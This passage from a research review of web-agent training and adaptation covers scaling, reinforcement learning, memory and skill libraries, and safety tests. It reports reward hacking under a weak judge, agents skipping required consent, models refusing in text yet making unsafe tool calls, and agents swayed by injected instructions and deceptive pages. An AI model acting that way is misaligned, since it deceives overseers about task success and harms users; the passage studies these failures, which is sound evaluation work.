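Chae and colleagues found that success generally rose with the number of cloned sites. But each site came with about 50 tasks, so an agent trained on more sites probably also had more examples. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) has the same problem. Its agents improved steadily as the training set grew from 240 generated apps to 969, but the apps were the training examples, so more apps also meant more examples.

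WebGym comes closest to separating the effect of subject variety from that of the number of tasks. Its tasks fall into 24 subject areas. Bai and colleagues trained one agent on all of them and another, in the same way, on a random half, which contained 53% of the tasks. Both agents practised on far fewer tasks than were available to them, so the second didn't run out of new examples. Its success rate on unseen sites peaked at 31.0%, compared with 34.5% for the agent trained on all 24 areas.

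Variety seems to help even when the amount of practice is the same, but the evidence is thin. A gap of 3.5 points on 1,167 tasks is only slightly more than chance might produce, although it appeared on easy, medium and hard tasks. The experiment also removed whole subjects, such as a type of shopping or travel, so it didn't test whether a hundred more shops would help an agent that has already practised on a thousand.

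Other results suggest that the number of sites matters less than what an agent can practise on them. Weblica also trained an agent on about 15,600 recorded copies of real sites. The agent trained on the 2,560 generated sites still did better on Online-Mind2Web (39.2% against 35.3%), though slightly worse on a shopping benchmark. An agent can practise more on the generated sites because they can save a changed profile or a full basket, while the recordings replay a limited set of responses.

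Lù and Reddy trained an agent on only six sites, and its success rate on WorkArena, which looks nothing like them, rose from 33.3% to 51.5%. They suggest that the six sites cover most of the basic skills, such as filling in forms and reading tables. Adding more demonstrations from the same sites helped less and less. Doubling them from 715 to 1,430 added 3.2 points on WebArena, and another 892 added 1.3.

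Training in only a few environments can also do harm. In *Agent World Model* (2026), which trains agents to call software tools rather than browse, practice in 10 environments made a model much worse, while 100 and then 526 made it better. *Agent-World* (2026), also on tool use, reports that the average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with about 2,000, with smaller gains after 500. Lù and Reddy's six sites may have been enough because their model copied a much stronger model, including its reasoning, on large and varied applications. An agent that learns from its own attempts in 10 small environments is more likely to learn tricks that work only there.

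### Learning from the agent's own attempts

WebRL, a 2024 method, introduced a curriculum that changes as the agent learns. According to *WEBSERV* (2025), WebRL generates new tasks from the agent's earlier attempts. Chae and colleagues add that these tasks target the agent's current weaknesses. An agent that can find a lamp but fails to filter by delivery date would get more tasks with filters. The reward comes from a separate model trained to judge whether an attempt succeeded.

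In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) first train a model to copy demonstrations, then let it attempt tasks on WebArena's replica sites, where a rule-based check rewards each attempt with 1 or 0. This training raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on WebArena-Lite from 8.5% to 44.8%.

WebAgent-R1's update is a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), extended to attempts with many steps. Within a group of attempts at the same task, attempt *i* with reward Rᵢ gets the score

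Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of eight attempts succeed, for example, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Let ρ be the probability that the updated model gives to a token in one of its earlier responses, divided by the probability that the model gave it at the time. Training then increases the average, over all these tokens, of

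min(ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ).

This makes the responses in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to move a probability much further in one update. The choice of tasks matters a lot because if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

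Every step in an attempt gets the same score. If the agent removes an extra lamp from the basket but later enters the wrong address, the update makes both actions less likely. Over many attempts, useful corrections should still become more likely, because they appear more often in successful attempts.

WebGym uses an even simpler update, which copies the agent's successful attempts and ignores the rest, so the agent's mistakes enter the training data only if it recovered from them. Bai and colleagues also dropped any step that left the screen unchanged. A shorter step limit cut off many slow recoveries but raised the peak success rate from 38.2% to 42.9%. They suggest the limit focused training on early, important decisions. An agent can evidently get much better on unfamiliar sites by making fewer mistakes, even if its training includes few long recoveries.

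### Copying first, then practice

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much training on demonstrations should come before reinforcement learning. Their model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, completed 32.0% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web with no extra training. It completed 47.0% after learning to imitate 412 demonstrations, and 67.0% after then undergoing reinforcement learning on about 2,200 tasks on live sites.

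Without first copying demonstrations, the model stayed about 10 points behind throughout its practice and hardly improved on hard tasks. A model that could not complete a task would rarely have produced a success to learn from. But a model that started from 1,900 demonstrations improved more slowly and ended lower than the one that started from 412. Yang and colleagues suspect that heavy imitation left it less able to change. The larger set was also less carefully selected, so lower quality may explain part of the difference.

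In Weblica's experiments, copying followed by reinforcement learning beat either one alone at all three model sizes, and the copying mattered most for the smaller models.

After reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues' agent also wrote about what was blocking it in a larger share of its steps, 23.7% compared with 14.2% before, while its average attempt shortened from 14.0 steps to 8.9. The researchers identified these steps by searching for typical phrases, so the figures don't measure how often the agent recovered. A direct test would start the agent just after a mistake and count how often it repaired the mistake, as the experiments with ReRail did.

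Training only on demonstrations can reach a similar level with far more data. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on demonstrations from GPT-5.4, including more than a million steps on websites, and it completed 63.4% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web. They rejected demonstrations with redundant steps, so the model probably saw few examples of recovering from mistakes.

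### Do the gains hold on sites absent from training?

WebGym provides the clearest evidence that training can improve an agent's performance on unseen sites, because Bai and colleagues removed every test site from the training data. But the 42.9% score probably overstates the improvement. It is the highest score the agent reached on the test tasks during training. The same kind of GPT-4o judge also supplied the training rewards and scored the test, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge accepts.

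OpenWebRL's much higher score is weaker evidence on this question. Yang and colleagues removed training tasks that overlapped with the benchmarks, but the agent may still have practised other tasks on the same websites. They also left out obscure and unstable sites, the ones most likely to be unfamiliar to a user's agent.

*OpAgent* (2026) tested an agent on 87 websites outside its training. An automatic judge scored it 1.55 points higher on average than the baseline model, but the score combines completion with the quality of the attempt, so it isn't a success rate. *DynaWeb* (2026) reports that an agent trained with WebRL did better than Llama-3.1-8B without such training on all 13 of the live WebVoyager sites listed. The WebRL agent's success rate ranged from 2.7% on Google Search to 57.5% on the Cambridge Dictionary site, while the other model's never exceeded 11.8%. WebRL was designed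 for practice on replica sites, so if this agent practised only on those, some of what it learned carried over to live ones.

### Why live sites are hard to train on

Live sites can't be reset, so attempts at the same task may start from different places, whereas GRPO assumes they all start from the same one. The last suitable lamp may sell out between the third attempt and the fourth, or the site may block one attempt and not the others. The update then penalises correct actions. Yang and colleagues' software retried failed page loads and recorded which failures the site caused. They also discarded groups in which every attempt had the same result, many of which came from broken sites.

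Replica sites can be reset, but *WEBSERV* points out that WebAgent-R1 lets several agents share one server, so one agent's changes can interfere with another's task.

Errors in the rewards can also mislead training. Suppose an agent succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a hard task, and a judge passes 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Half of the rewarded attempts would then be failures. When Yang and colleagues used an untrained 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, the agent's training rewards went up while its real success rate fell well below that of agents trained with better judges. The agent had learned to earn rewards without completing the tasks, a problem known as reward hacking. After they trained a judge of the same size on 12,500 of GPT-4.1's verdicts, it worked about as well as GPT-4.1.

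A program that checks a database avoids this kind of persuasion, but it can still be wrong. In a small human review of Chae and colleagues' cloned sites, the automatic checks were right only 76% of the time. Most of the errors occurred because resetting a site changed its random data, which made the stored answer outdated. Running the checks again fixed these errors.

Training on live sites can also affect other people, because an agent that practises checkout on a real shop places thousands of real orders. Awadallah and colleagues forbade their demonstrator to create accounts, pay or send messages on live sites, and used a separate model to stop any attempt that was about to do so. Live practice under these rules can't teach an agent how to complete an order, so the researchers built six imitation sites, including an email service and a marketplace. There the agent could complete irreversible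 steps, and a program could inspect the database afterwards.

### Do larger general models make this training unnecessary?

Awadallah and colleagues' results provide the strongest case for relying on larger models. GPT-5.4, with suitable software around it, completed 83.4% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. The best model they trained, which has 27 billion parameters and learned from GPT-5.4's demonstrations, completed 72.3%. The gap was wider on a benchmark of less common tasks, where GPT-5.4 completed 57.4% and the trained model completed 40.2%.

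Lù and Reddy's scores also suggest that model size helps most on new sites. Their 9-billion-parameter model, which was trained on WebArena's sites, matched an untrained model three times its size on that benchmark. On WorkArena, which neither model was trained on, the larger model scored 57.0% and the smaller one 51.5%.

But larger models have not always done better. WebGym's 8-billion-parameter agent completed 42.9% of tasks on unseen sites, while GPT-5 completed 29.8% of a sample of 300 of the same tasks. GPT-5 worked with a simple prompt and numbered marks on its screenshots, so better software might have narrowed the gap. OpenWebRL's 4-billion-parameter agent scored 67.0%, slightly above the 63.7% scored by Qwen3-VL-235B, the much larger model whose demonstrations it had copied.

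A general model may still have been trained to use the web, as OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra's training showed. The strong results of general models are therefore evidence against training a separate agent for every website, but much weaker evidence against training a model to use websites at all.

Practice on one site can still help a company that needs an agent to work on that site every day. Chae and colleagues trained agents built on small models on clones of single WebArena sites, and the agents' success kept rising over successive rounds of practice. None of these comparisons measures how much a frontier model would gain from the same practice.

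## Can an agent adapt to a new page while it works?

An agent can adapt to a page without retraining if it writes down what it learns and reads the notes later. This is a form of test-time adaptation, which changes how an agent acts during use without changing the model itself. The notes can last for one task or accumulate over many, and they can go out of date when the site changes.

### Notes within one task

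In one of Savadikar and colleagues' map tasks, an agent that rewrote its memory at every step dropped its note that the browser software had rejected a "clear" command. It kept trying the command.

AMBER, the researchers' alternative, only ever adds to the memory. Each step runs as follows:

1. The model receives the task, the current page and all its earlier notes.
2. It reasons and chooses an action.
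3. Before it sees the result, it writes a note about what it has found and done.
4. The software carries out the action, adds the note to the memory, and discards the page and the reasoning.

An error message enters the memory one step late, after the model has seen it on the next page. Reinforcement learning trains the model on what to write to memory, with no separate reward for good notes.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with three kinds of memory and ran each five times on WebArena-Lite, leaving out the GitLab tasks. They also tested the untrained models with the full history of pages:

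| What the model keeps | Success, 9B model | Success, 27B model | Prompt length at step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past reasoning and actions | 28.4% | 44.6% | 9,000 tokens |
| Notes it rewrites | 32.8% | 46.8% | 4,000 tokens |
| Notes it only adds to (AMBER) | 36.9% | 48.8% | 7,400 tokens |
| Full history, no training | 34.2% | 45.4% | 90,000 tokens |

AMBER only slightly outperforms the untrained model that sees the full history, but AMBER's prompt is about a twelfth as long. Better training examples also raised the 9B model that rewrites its notes to 35.6%, so rewriting can work if the model learns to do it carefully.

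After the software first rejected a command, the AMBER agent repeated it 1.29 times on average, compared with 1.95 times for the agent that rewrote its notes. The difference was larger for long loops: AMBER repeated a command six or more times in 3.3% of cases, compared with 15.4% for the other agent.

These figures cover only commands that produced a clear error message. When a click does nothing and gives no error, the agent has to work out that the click failed before it can write a useful note. A permanent note can also be wrong. If the agent reads the wrong product page and writes that the lamp arrives on Thursday, it can add a correction later, but the mistake stays in the memory.

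### Written workflows

AMBER starts each task with an empty memory. In *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), the agent keeps routines that worked and reuses them in later tasks on the same site. After each attempt, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. If so, the model extracts common routines and replaces the details with placeholders, such as "{product-name}" for "dry cat food". Each step of a stored routine describes the page, the reasoning and the action. The agent reads these routines as part of its prompt.

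An agent can build new workflows from ones it has already learned. On the map site, the agent first learned to find a place by name, then used that workflow as the start of a longer one for finding the place's zip code.

With GPT-4, the agent completed 35.5% of WebArena's tasks. A similar agent without workflows completed 15.0% when it read only the accessibility tree, as this one did, and 23.5% when it also read the page code. On the map site, most of the improvement came within about the first 40 tasks. Many WebArena tasks share a template, which could make workflows too easy to reuse, so the researchers also tested the agent on 197 tasks from different templates. It completed 33.2% of them, compared with 20.5% without workflows.

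This is good evidence that an agent can learn a new site over a few dozen tasks, but weaker evidence about a first visit, when the memory is empty. The gain also seems smaller for stronger models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, workflows raised the success rate only from 32.7% to 36.3%. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) also criticizes the method for learning nothing from failures or recoveries.

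### Skills the agent can run

A skill library can also hold programs, which the agent calls like any other action. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, present a method called ASI that tests each program before storing it:

1. A model turns a successful attempt into one or more functions, such as a search for reviews containing a given word.
2. It rewrites the attempt to use the new functions and removes everything after the last call. Otherwise the agent could pass the test just by repeating the answer it already had.
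3. The software runs the shortened attempt, and the agent finishes the task from there.
4. The functions enter the library only if a model judges the task complete, the attempt used at least one of them, and every call changed the page.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ASI completed 40.4% of WebArena tasks, about four points more than an agent using written workflows, and took fewer steps. Testing the skills seems to matter as much as letting the agent run them. In a separate comparison, tested skills that the agent could only read scored 4.2 points higher than untested written ones, and letting the agent run them added another 3.7 points.

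Some skills also work on other sites. Most shops have a search box, so a general search function is likely to transfer. A function that clicks links named "Marketing" and "All Reviews" works only where those links exist, so the agent has to revise it or write another for sites without them.

ASI learns from the tasks it is given, but an agent could also explore a site before it has a task. In *SkillWeaver*, Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o propose short skills for each site, practise them, turn the successful attempts into code, and test and debug the code. On Drugs.com, it produced a function that identifies a pill from its imprint, colour and shape. According to the function's log, "Search" had matched several buttons, and a more specific description of the button fixed this.

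After 160 rounds of practice or testing per site, the skills raised the success rate on live websites by a relative 39.8%, though that test covered only 57 tasks on four sites. For WebArena, the paper reports a relative gain of 31.8% in its abstract but 39.8% in its results section. GPT-4o-mini gained more, 54.3%, so a weaker agent can benefit from a stronger agent's exploration.

*WALT* (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) builds tools around functions the site already offers, such as searching, filtering and posting. An agent demonstrates a function, a model turns the demonstration into a tool with defined inputs, and another agent tests it. Where possible, the tool opens a URL directly instead of clicking through the interface. A search for a lamp could then take a single step, and it would still work after a redesign that moved the search box, as long as the site kept the same URL format.

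### Advice from earlier attempts

*WebCoach* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) stores failed attempts as well as successful ones. A small model condenses each finished attempt into a few sentences, with the outcome and the main errors or useful steps. During a new task, software finds the five stored attempts most similar to the current one. Another model, the coach, reads them and usually adds nothing. If it predicts that the agent will fail, or finds a faster route, it adds a sentence or two of advice to the agent's prompt, which might be a warning that earlier agents got stuck in a loop after clicking "Next".

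The researchers tested three open models on the live WebVoyager tasks. These are the results with an 8-billion-parameter coach:

| Model | No coach | Coach with GPT-4o's attempts | Coach with the agent's own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-7B | 32.8% | 29.1% | 31.1% |
| Qwen-VL-32B | 49.5% | 56.5% | 57.1% |
| Skywork-38B | 47.3% | 57.4% | 61.4% |

The smallest model did slightly worse with advice, perhaps because it could not use the advice well. The coach raised Skywork's average time per task from 215 to 395 seconds, although the agent took slightly fewer steps.

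The agent software judged its own success in these runs, so the rates may be too high. The experiment also did not test a coach without a memory, so some of the gain may come from having a second model look at the task rather than from the stored experience.

### When the site changes after the agent has learned it

All of these methods store what worked on a site at one time. Chen, Zhou and Li (2026), in *SkillShift-Bench*, tested what happens when the site then changes. They wrote 355 tasks for three self-hosted systems: GitLab, the shop software Magento, and WordPress. Agents learned their skills on an original version of each site, and the researchers then introduced three kinds of change:

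- **Contextual shift** changes the version or theme. GitLab moves from version 12.0 to 16.0, Magento from 1.9 to 2.4, and WordPress from one theme to another. Menus, page layouts and procedures may change, but the data and the goals stay the same.
- **Perceptual shift** alters fonts, spacing and button styles, along with the names and tags in the page's code. Every function still works.
- **Execution shift** covers the page with a pop-up that blocks every click until the agent closes it. It appears once per task.

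The second and third shifts apply to both the original and the changed sites, which gives six conditions. The researchers checked by hand that every task remained possible in all six, though they didn't measure how well people would do. They tested the four methods above with DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows success rates averaged over the three models:

| Condition | Written workflows | ASI | SkillWeaver | WALT |
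|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original site | 50.1% | 53.7% | 35.1% | 46.8% |
| Original, altered appearance and code | 43.4% | 48.8% | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Original, pop-up | 22.5% | 24.4% | 15.6% | 25.5% |
| Changed site | 41.3% | 41.8% | 17.8% | 41.2% |
| Changed, altered appearance and code | 37.7% | 33.2% | 13.9% | 32.7% |
| Changed, pop-up | 16.9% | 15.8% | 9.7% | 19.1% |

Every method did worse on the changed site, and pop-ups lowered performance the most. In recorded runs on Magento with GPT-5 mini and ASI, the agent failed differently depending on the type of change. On the original site, it found the total of the last five completed orders in five steps. After the version change, it reported an outdated figure in one step without looking for the new orders page. In a task with altered code, it kept trying to choose an option from what was now a table header. In a task with a pop-up, it detected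 a problem and asked whether it could proceed, but never closed the pop-up.

These drops don't show that old skills misled the agents. ASI called a learned skill only 0.16 times per task, and 0.05 times on the changed sites with pop-ups. At most one task in 20 in that condition used a skill, so failed skill calls can't explain most of the 26-point fall from 41.8% to 15.8%. Much of the fall probably came from a general weakness in handling pop-ups that cover the page, although agents in the WAREX tests usually coped with pop-ups that had a close button.

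SkillWeaver's results hint that relying on old skills may hurt an agent when sites change. It called skills most often, 1.35 times per task, and lost about half its success rate on the changed sites, while the other methods lost between 6 and 12 points. But the drop may have other causes, since SkillWeaver also runs on different agent software and its skills rarely caused an error message. The benchmark doesn't include an agent without skills, which would show how much harder the new versions of the sites are in themselves.

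### Checking an action against the current page

Chen and colleagues also propose a remedy that leaves the skill library alone and changes how the agent chooses between actions:

1. The model proposes two next actions, which can be ordinary clicks or stored skills.
2. Software checks the current page for each action's target: whether it exists, is visible and enabled, and has nothing covering it.
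3. A score combines these checks with the action's relevance, likely progress and risk. A poor score counts against an action but doesn't rule it out.
4. The model compares the two actions, with the scores and checks in front of it, and picks one.

If a pop-up covers "Add to basket", for instance, closing it should beat clicking the button.

With GPT-5 mini and ASI's fixed library, this reranking raised average success across the six conditions from 37.9% to 41.3%. It helped most on the original sites with pop-ups, where success rose from 26.7% to 33.2%. On the changed sites without further disturbance, it added only half a percentage point. Reranking therefore seems to help an agent get past an obstacle but to do little when a redesign has changed the procedure.

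In a test on Magento, the agent completed 32.7% of tasks when it took the model's first suggestion, 37.0% when the model compared two suggestions without the page checks, and 39.2% when it compared them with the checks. About two-thirds of the gain came from having the model compare two suggestions. Success fell to 27.9% when the software took the action with the higher score, so the checks were useful as information for the model but not as a replacement for its judgement.

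An agent could instead relearn its skills on the changed site. On Magento, the relearned library scored 35.1% with altered appearance and code and 14.9% with pop-ups, slightly below the old library's 36.8% and 16.7%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 114 tasks, which would make each difference two tasks. The comparison also omits the changed site without added disturbances, where relearning should be most likely to help.

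### How much old experience to keep

Old experience gives an agent more examples to learn from, but more of them may be out of date. Chen and colleagues analyse this trade-off for an idealised agent that learns only from its last *W* attempts. Let *K* be the total number of attempts, and let *V* measure how much the site changes over all of them. The agent's shortfall is the reward it loses compared with an agent that always knew the best policy for the site as it stood. Leaving out constants, factors for the size of the problem and a smaller random term, the shortfall is at most about

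K / √W + W V.

The first term is the loss from learning from few examples, and it shrinks as *W* grows. The second is the loss from outdated examples. After each change to the site, old attempts keep misleading the agent until they drop out of its memory, which takes *W* attempts. The two losses balance when *W* is about (K / V)^(2/3). If a site changes eight times as much over the same number of attempts, the agent should keep only a quarter as many attempts in memory.

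With that choice of *W*, the total shortfall grows no faster than about K^(2/3) V^(1/3), so the average shortfall per attempt is at most about (V / K)^(1/3). This bound halves if the agent makes eight times as many attempts while the total change stays the same. But if the site keeps changing at a steady rate, *V* grows in proportion to *K*, and more attempts don't lower the bound.

The proof assumes a limited set of possible situations and an agent that is told in advance how much the site will change. The comparison also penalizes both agents for departing from their original behavior. The reranking method used in the experiments doesn't estimate any of these quantities, so the theorem doesn't guarantee its results. Still, the trade-off applies to any stored experience, and none of the libraries in the benchmark bases an expiry date on how often a site changes.

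### Looking ahead before acting

Memory is little help with a button the agent has never seen, but the agent can try the button to see what it does before committing to it. In tree search, the agent tries several actions, scores the page each one leads to, returns to the starting point, and continues from the most promising result. Exploring three actions at each of two steps takes 3 + 9 = 12 trial actions, plus the work of getting back each time. Doing this at every step of a 20-step order would take 240 trial actions.

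*Agent Workflow Memory* reports results for AutoEval, a simpler kind of exploration in which a model evaluates the agent's attempts and the agent refines them. AutoEval averaged 46.7 steps per WebArena task and completed 20.2% of the tasks, while the agent with written workflows averaged 5.9 steps and completed 35.5%. The comparison doesn't include tree search, but it shows that repeated attempts can add many steps.

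Tree search also needs a reliable way to return to an earlier state. Researchers can restore a replica site's saved state before each trial, but on a live shop, clicking "Place order" places an order that going back doesn't undo. The agent can't count on replaying its earlier steps either. ReTrace had to check whether replay worked even on desktop test machines.

An agent can avoid these side effects by predicting what an action will do instead of trying it. WebDreamer, a method from 2024, has a language model describe the likely outcome of each candidate action, then scores the descriptions to choose an action. Later systems train the predictor. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) trains it to describe what an action changes on the page, and *WebEvolver* (2025) trains it alongside the agent. Each prediction requires extra model calls.

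Prediction works best for ordinary controls. A model can predict that "Add to basket" will add one lamp to the basket because its training data describes thousands of shops. It has less information to use when an unfamiliar checkout has a button marked "Continue", which might open a review page or charge the card. If the same model chooses the action and predicts the result, it is likely to misinterpret the button both times.

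An agent does worse if it always follows a predictor that is less accurate than its own first choice. Suppose the agent's first choice is right 95% of the time and the predictor's top-ranked action is right 90% of the time. Over ten steps, with no recovery, following the predictor lowers the chance of making no mistakes from 60% to 35%. Chen and colleagues' software similarly lowered success when it followed the scores without letting the model compare the actions. Predicting several steps ahead is riskier still, because each later prediction builds on a predicted page that may never appear.

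### When adaptation entrenches a mistake

Written workflows and ASI both depend on a model to judge which attempts succeeded. As with rewards in training, the judge's mistakes matter most where the agent rarely succeeds, because failures mistaken for successes then make up a larger share of the examples the agent learns from. The saved workflows and functions are therefore least reliable on the sites where the agent needs them most. ASI uses a second run to remove functions that don't work, but the same kind of judge decides whether that run succeeded, so it may approve the same mistake twice.

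An agent can also fail to use a memory that contains what it needs. *AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could work out a user's preferences, such as travelling by bicycle, from recordings of earlier tasks. Gemini 3 Pro completed 7.7% of the new tasks without the recordings, 15.6% when it could look up relevant ones, and 82.9% when the researchers told it the preference. People could identify the preference from the recordings about 86% of the time. The tasks test adaptation to a user rather than to a page, but an agent with a large skill library also has to find the right entry and apply it.

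Adaptation is most likely to be worthwhile when an agent returns often to a site that changes slowly and clearly shows whether an action worked. Checking a stored procedure against the page before using it also helps. SkillWeaver does some of this by hiding skills whose starting conditions the current page doesn't meet.

That check won't catch every change. Suppose an agent learned to order lamps when the shop offered only next-day delivery. The shop later adds a slower option and makes it the default. Every button in the stored workflow still works, so the agent follows it without changing the delivery option and orders a lamp with the slower delivery. If the judge passes the attempt because it produced an order number, the agent stores the same workflow again.

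## Do an agent's safety habits hold on unfamiliar or hostile pages?

Models that refuse a harmful request in chat often act on it when they have software tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models the same harmful requests in chat and with tools. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe action when it had tools.

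Developers train and test a model's safety habits mostly on text, where being careful means writing a refusal or a warning. A web agent should also ask before it pays, leave unrelated account settings alone, and ignore instructions that a stranger has put in a product review. A checkout page looks nothing like a conversation, so distribution shift can affect a model's safety habits as well as its skills.

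### Refusing in words and refusing in actions

In 2024, Kumar, Lau and colleagues reported that models trained to refuse harmful requests in chat refused them less often when operating a browser. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) cites that result as a reason to test whole agents and not only the models inside them.

Gupta and colleagues gave models tools for actions such as placing a trade or changing a student's grade. A program flagged unsafe calls, such as a trade without the required approval. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of the harmful chat requests, but made an unsafe call for 52% of those when it had tools. Command R 7B had the lowest figure, 10%, mainly because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe.

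Safety reminders in the model's standing instructions lowered the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. The requests also had different wording in the versions with tools, which may explain part of the gap.

The researchers also looked for the cause inside the models and found, in each one, a pattern of internal activity that separated harmful requests from harmless ones. This pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted unsafe calls. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, but mostly because the models stopped calling tools, not because they made safer calls.

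A model can refuse a harmful request in writing and still make the tool call that carries it out. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found a genuine refusal in the same response as 33.6% of the harmful tool calls it studied. Further training on written refusals alone reduced the rate at which three models accepted harmful requests as tool calls by 20 to 62 percentage points, but the same training didn't transfer cleanly to every model.

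Training an agent on refusals in its own format seems to help a great deal, even when there are few of them. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a desktop agent avoided 66.3% of the attacks in a safety test, but only 13.0% when 81 recorded refusals were left out of its training. Awadallah and colleagues used instruction-following and safety examples for just 0.1% of Fara-1.5's training mix. They had a model reword harmful tasks in many ways so that the agent would learn to recognise the kind of request rather than specific wording.

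*Fara-7B* (2025) reported that the earlier Fara model refused 94.2% of harmful tasks in a chat-style test and 81.9% in a web test. OpenAI's computer-use model refused 84.6% in the chat-style test and 69.3% in the web test. The two tests used different tasks, so the gaps can't be attributed to browsing alone.

Newer frontier models refuse more malicious tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the model refused 93.75% of 112 malicious computer tasks without added safeguards, compared with 81.7% for Opus 4.8. However, in tests of phone-use agents, *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) found that most commercial agents sometimes noticed open threats and personal attacks but rarely reacted when a normal-looking action had a harmful purpose. Agents also refused more often over a whole task than at its first step.

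### Keeping to the rules during ordinary work

Most users want something harmless, such as a corrected customer record, and the danger is that the agent breaks a rule along the way. ST-WebAgentBench, from IBM Research, tests this with 375 tasks on self-hosted copies of GitLab, an online shop's back office and SuiteCRM, a program for managing customers. The tasks carry 3,057 rules, which the researchers call policies:

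| Type of rule | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 322 | Ask before deleting a customer record |
| Boundaries | 1,120 | Don't open financial reports |
| Strict execution | 959 | Don't invent a bank account for an expense claim |
| Hierarchy | 152 | Keep new projects private even if the user wants them public |
| Security | 386 | Ignore instructions hidden in a form field |
| Error handling | 118 | Report a maintenance notice and stop |

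The software repeats the rules in every observation, so the agent doesn't have to remember them. The organisation's rules take priority over the user's preferences, which take priority over the task.

The main measure is completion under policy (CuP). For *N* tasks, let Cᵢ be 1 if the agent completed task *i* and 0 if not, and let Vᵢ be the number of times it broke a rule. Then

CuP = (1/N) Σ Cᵢ · 1[Vᵢ = 0],

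where the last factor is 1 if the agent broke no rule and 0 otherwise. An agent therefore gets no credit for doing nothing, and none for finishing by breaking a rule. Levy and colleagues tested three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Agent | Completed | Completed within the rules | Within the rules on all three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 33.8% | 20.0% | 5% |
| WorkArena Legacy | 26.0% | 15.0% | 3% |
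| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 2% |

The first two columns count a success on any of three attempts. On average, the agents completed 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% within the rules, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a breach. Agent Workflow Memory, which reuses written routines, completed the most tasks but failed to get required consent 37 times, compared with 4 for WorkArena Legacy. Levy and colleagues suspect that its learned routines bypass the consent step. WebVoyager seldom got far enough for the rules to apply, so its small gap between the two rates doesn't show that it is careful.

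The share of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule fell from 18.2% with one active rule to 7.1% with five or more, while the share completed regardless of rules hardly changed. Some of that drop is expected because each added rule is another chance to fail. An agent that kept each rule 90% of the time would keep one rule in 90% of tasks, but all eight rules in only 43%. Agents may therefore be no worse at following each rule when several apply at once.

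GPT-4o is well behind the models of late 2026, so the percentages are out of date. The test is still useful because it shows how much a plain success rate can leave out.

### Changing privacy settings on live sites

Sometimes the user's request is itself about safety. Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *WebSP-Eval*, asked agents to do things such as reject cookies, make a profile private or end old login sessions. The test has 200 task instances on 28 live websites, most of which require an account. Before each attempt, software put the relevant setting into a known position. The agents attempted every task twice, once with directions to the right settings page and once without:

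| Model | With directions | Without directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.5% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.5% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.5% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.0% | 20.0% |

Agents had particular trouble with on-off switches. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed because of a switch in 49 of the 98 tasks that involved one. Even Gemini 3 Pro did so in 18, while links caused it to fail in only 7 of 172 tasks. Ramesh and colleagues tested 62 tasks with the switch starting in each position. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 19 of these only when the setting started on, and on 8 only when it started off. Most of the tasks involved switching something off, so an agent that clicks without checking will often succeed when the setting starts on, but the same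 click can turn data sharing back on when it starts off.

Among the larger groups of tasks, agents did worst on profile visibility, where six of the eight models completed fewer than half of the 22 tasks. On the game shop Steam, seven of the eight completed fewer than half of the 17 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly unticked two email options on Steam but never scrolled down to "Save Changes", so the settings stayed the same. Such an error leaves the user wrongly believing that a setting protects them.

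Most of the Claude models' failures came from reaching the limit of 20 main actions or ten minutes, so their scores may partly reflect slow work. Ramesh and colleagues also report that Steam renamed a cookie menu during the experiments.

### Pages that an opponent designs

Attackers design hostile pages to confuse agents, which a site redesign may do only by accident. Let f(π, W) be the probability that policy π does something harmful on website W. An ordinary test estimates the average of f over some collection of sites, but an attacker looks for a W where f is high and can then publish that page. An agent can therefore have a very low average and still fail nearly every time on the attacker's page.

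Some hostile pages use deceptive design. A shop might tick "add insurance" in advance or make the "no thanks" link hard to see. Ramesh and colleagues cite several studies in which such designs steered web agents away from what the user had asked for. The fake bitcoin offer in the WAREX tests, which three models accepted on most tasks, worked similarly. People can fall for these designs too, but an agent working alone may accept an extra charge before anyone sees the page.

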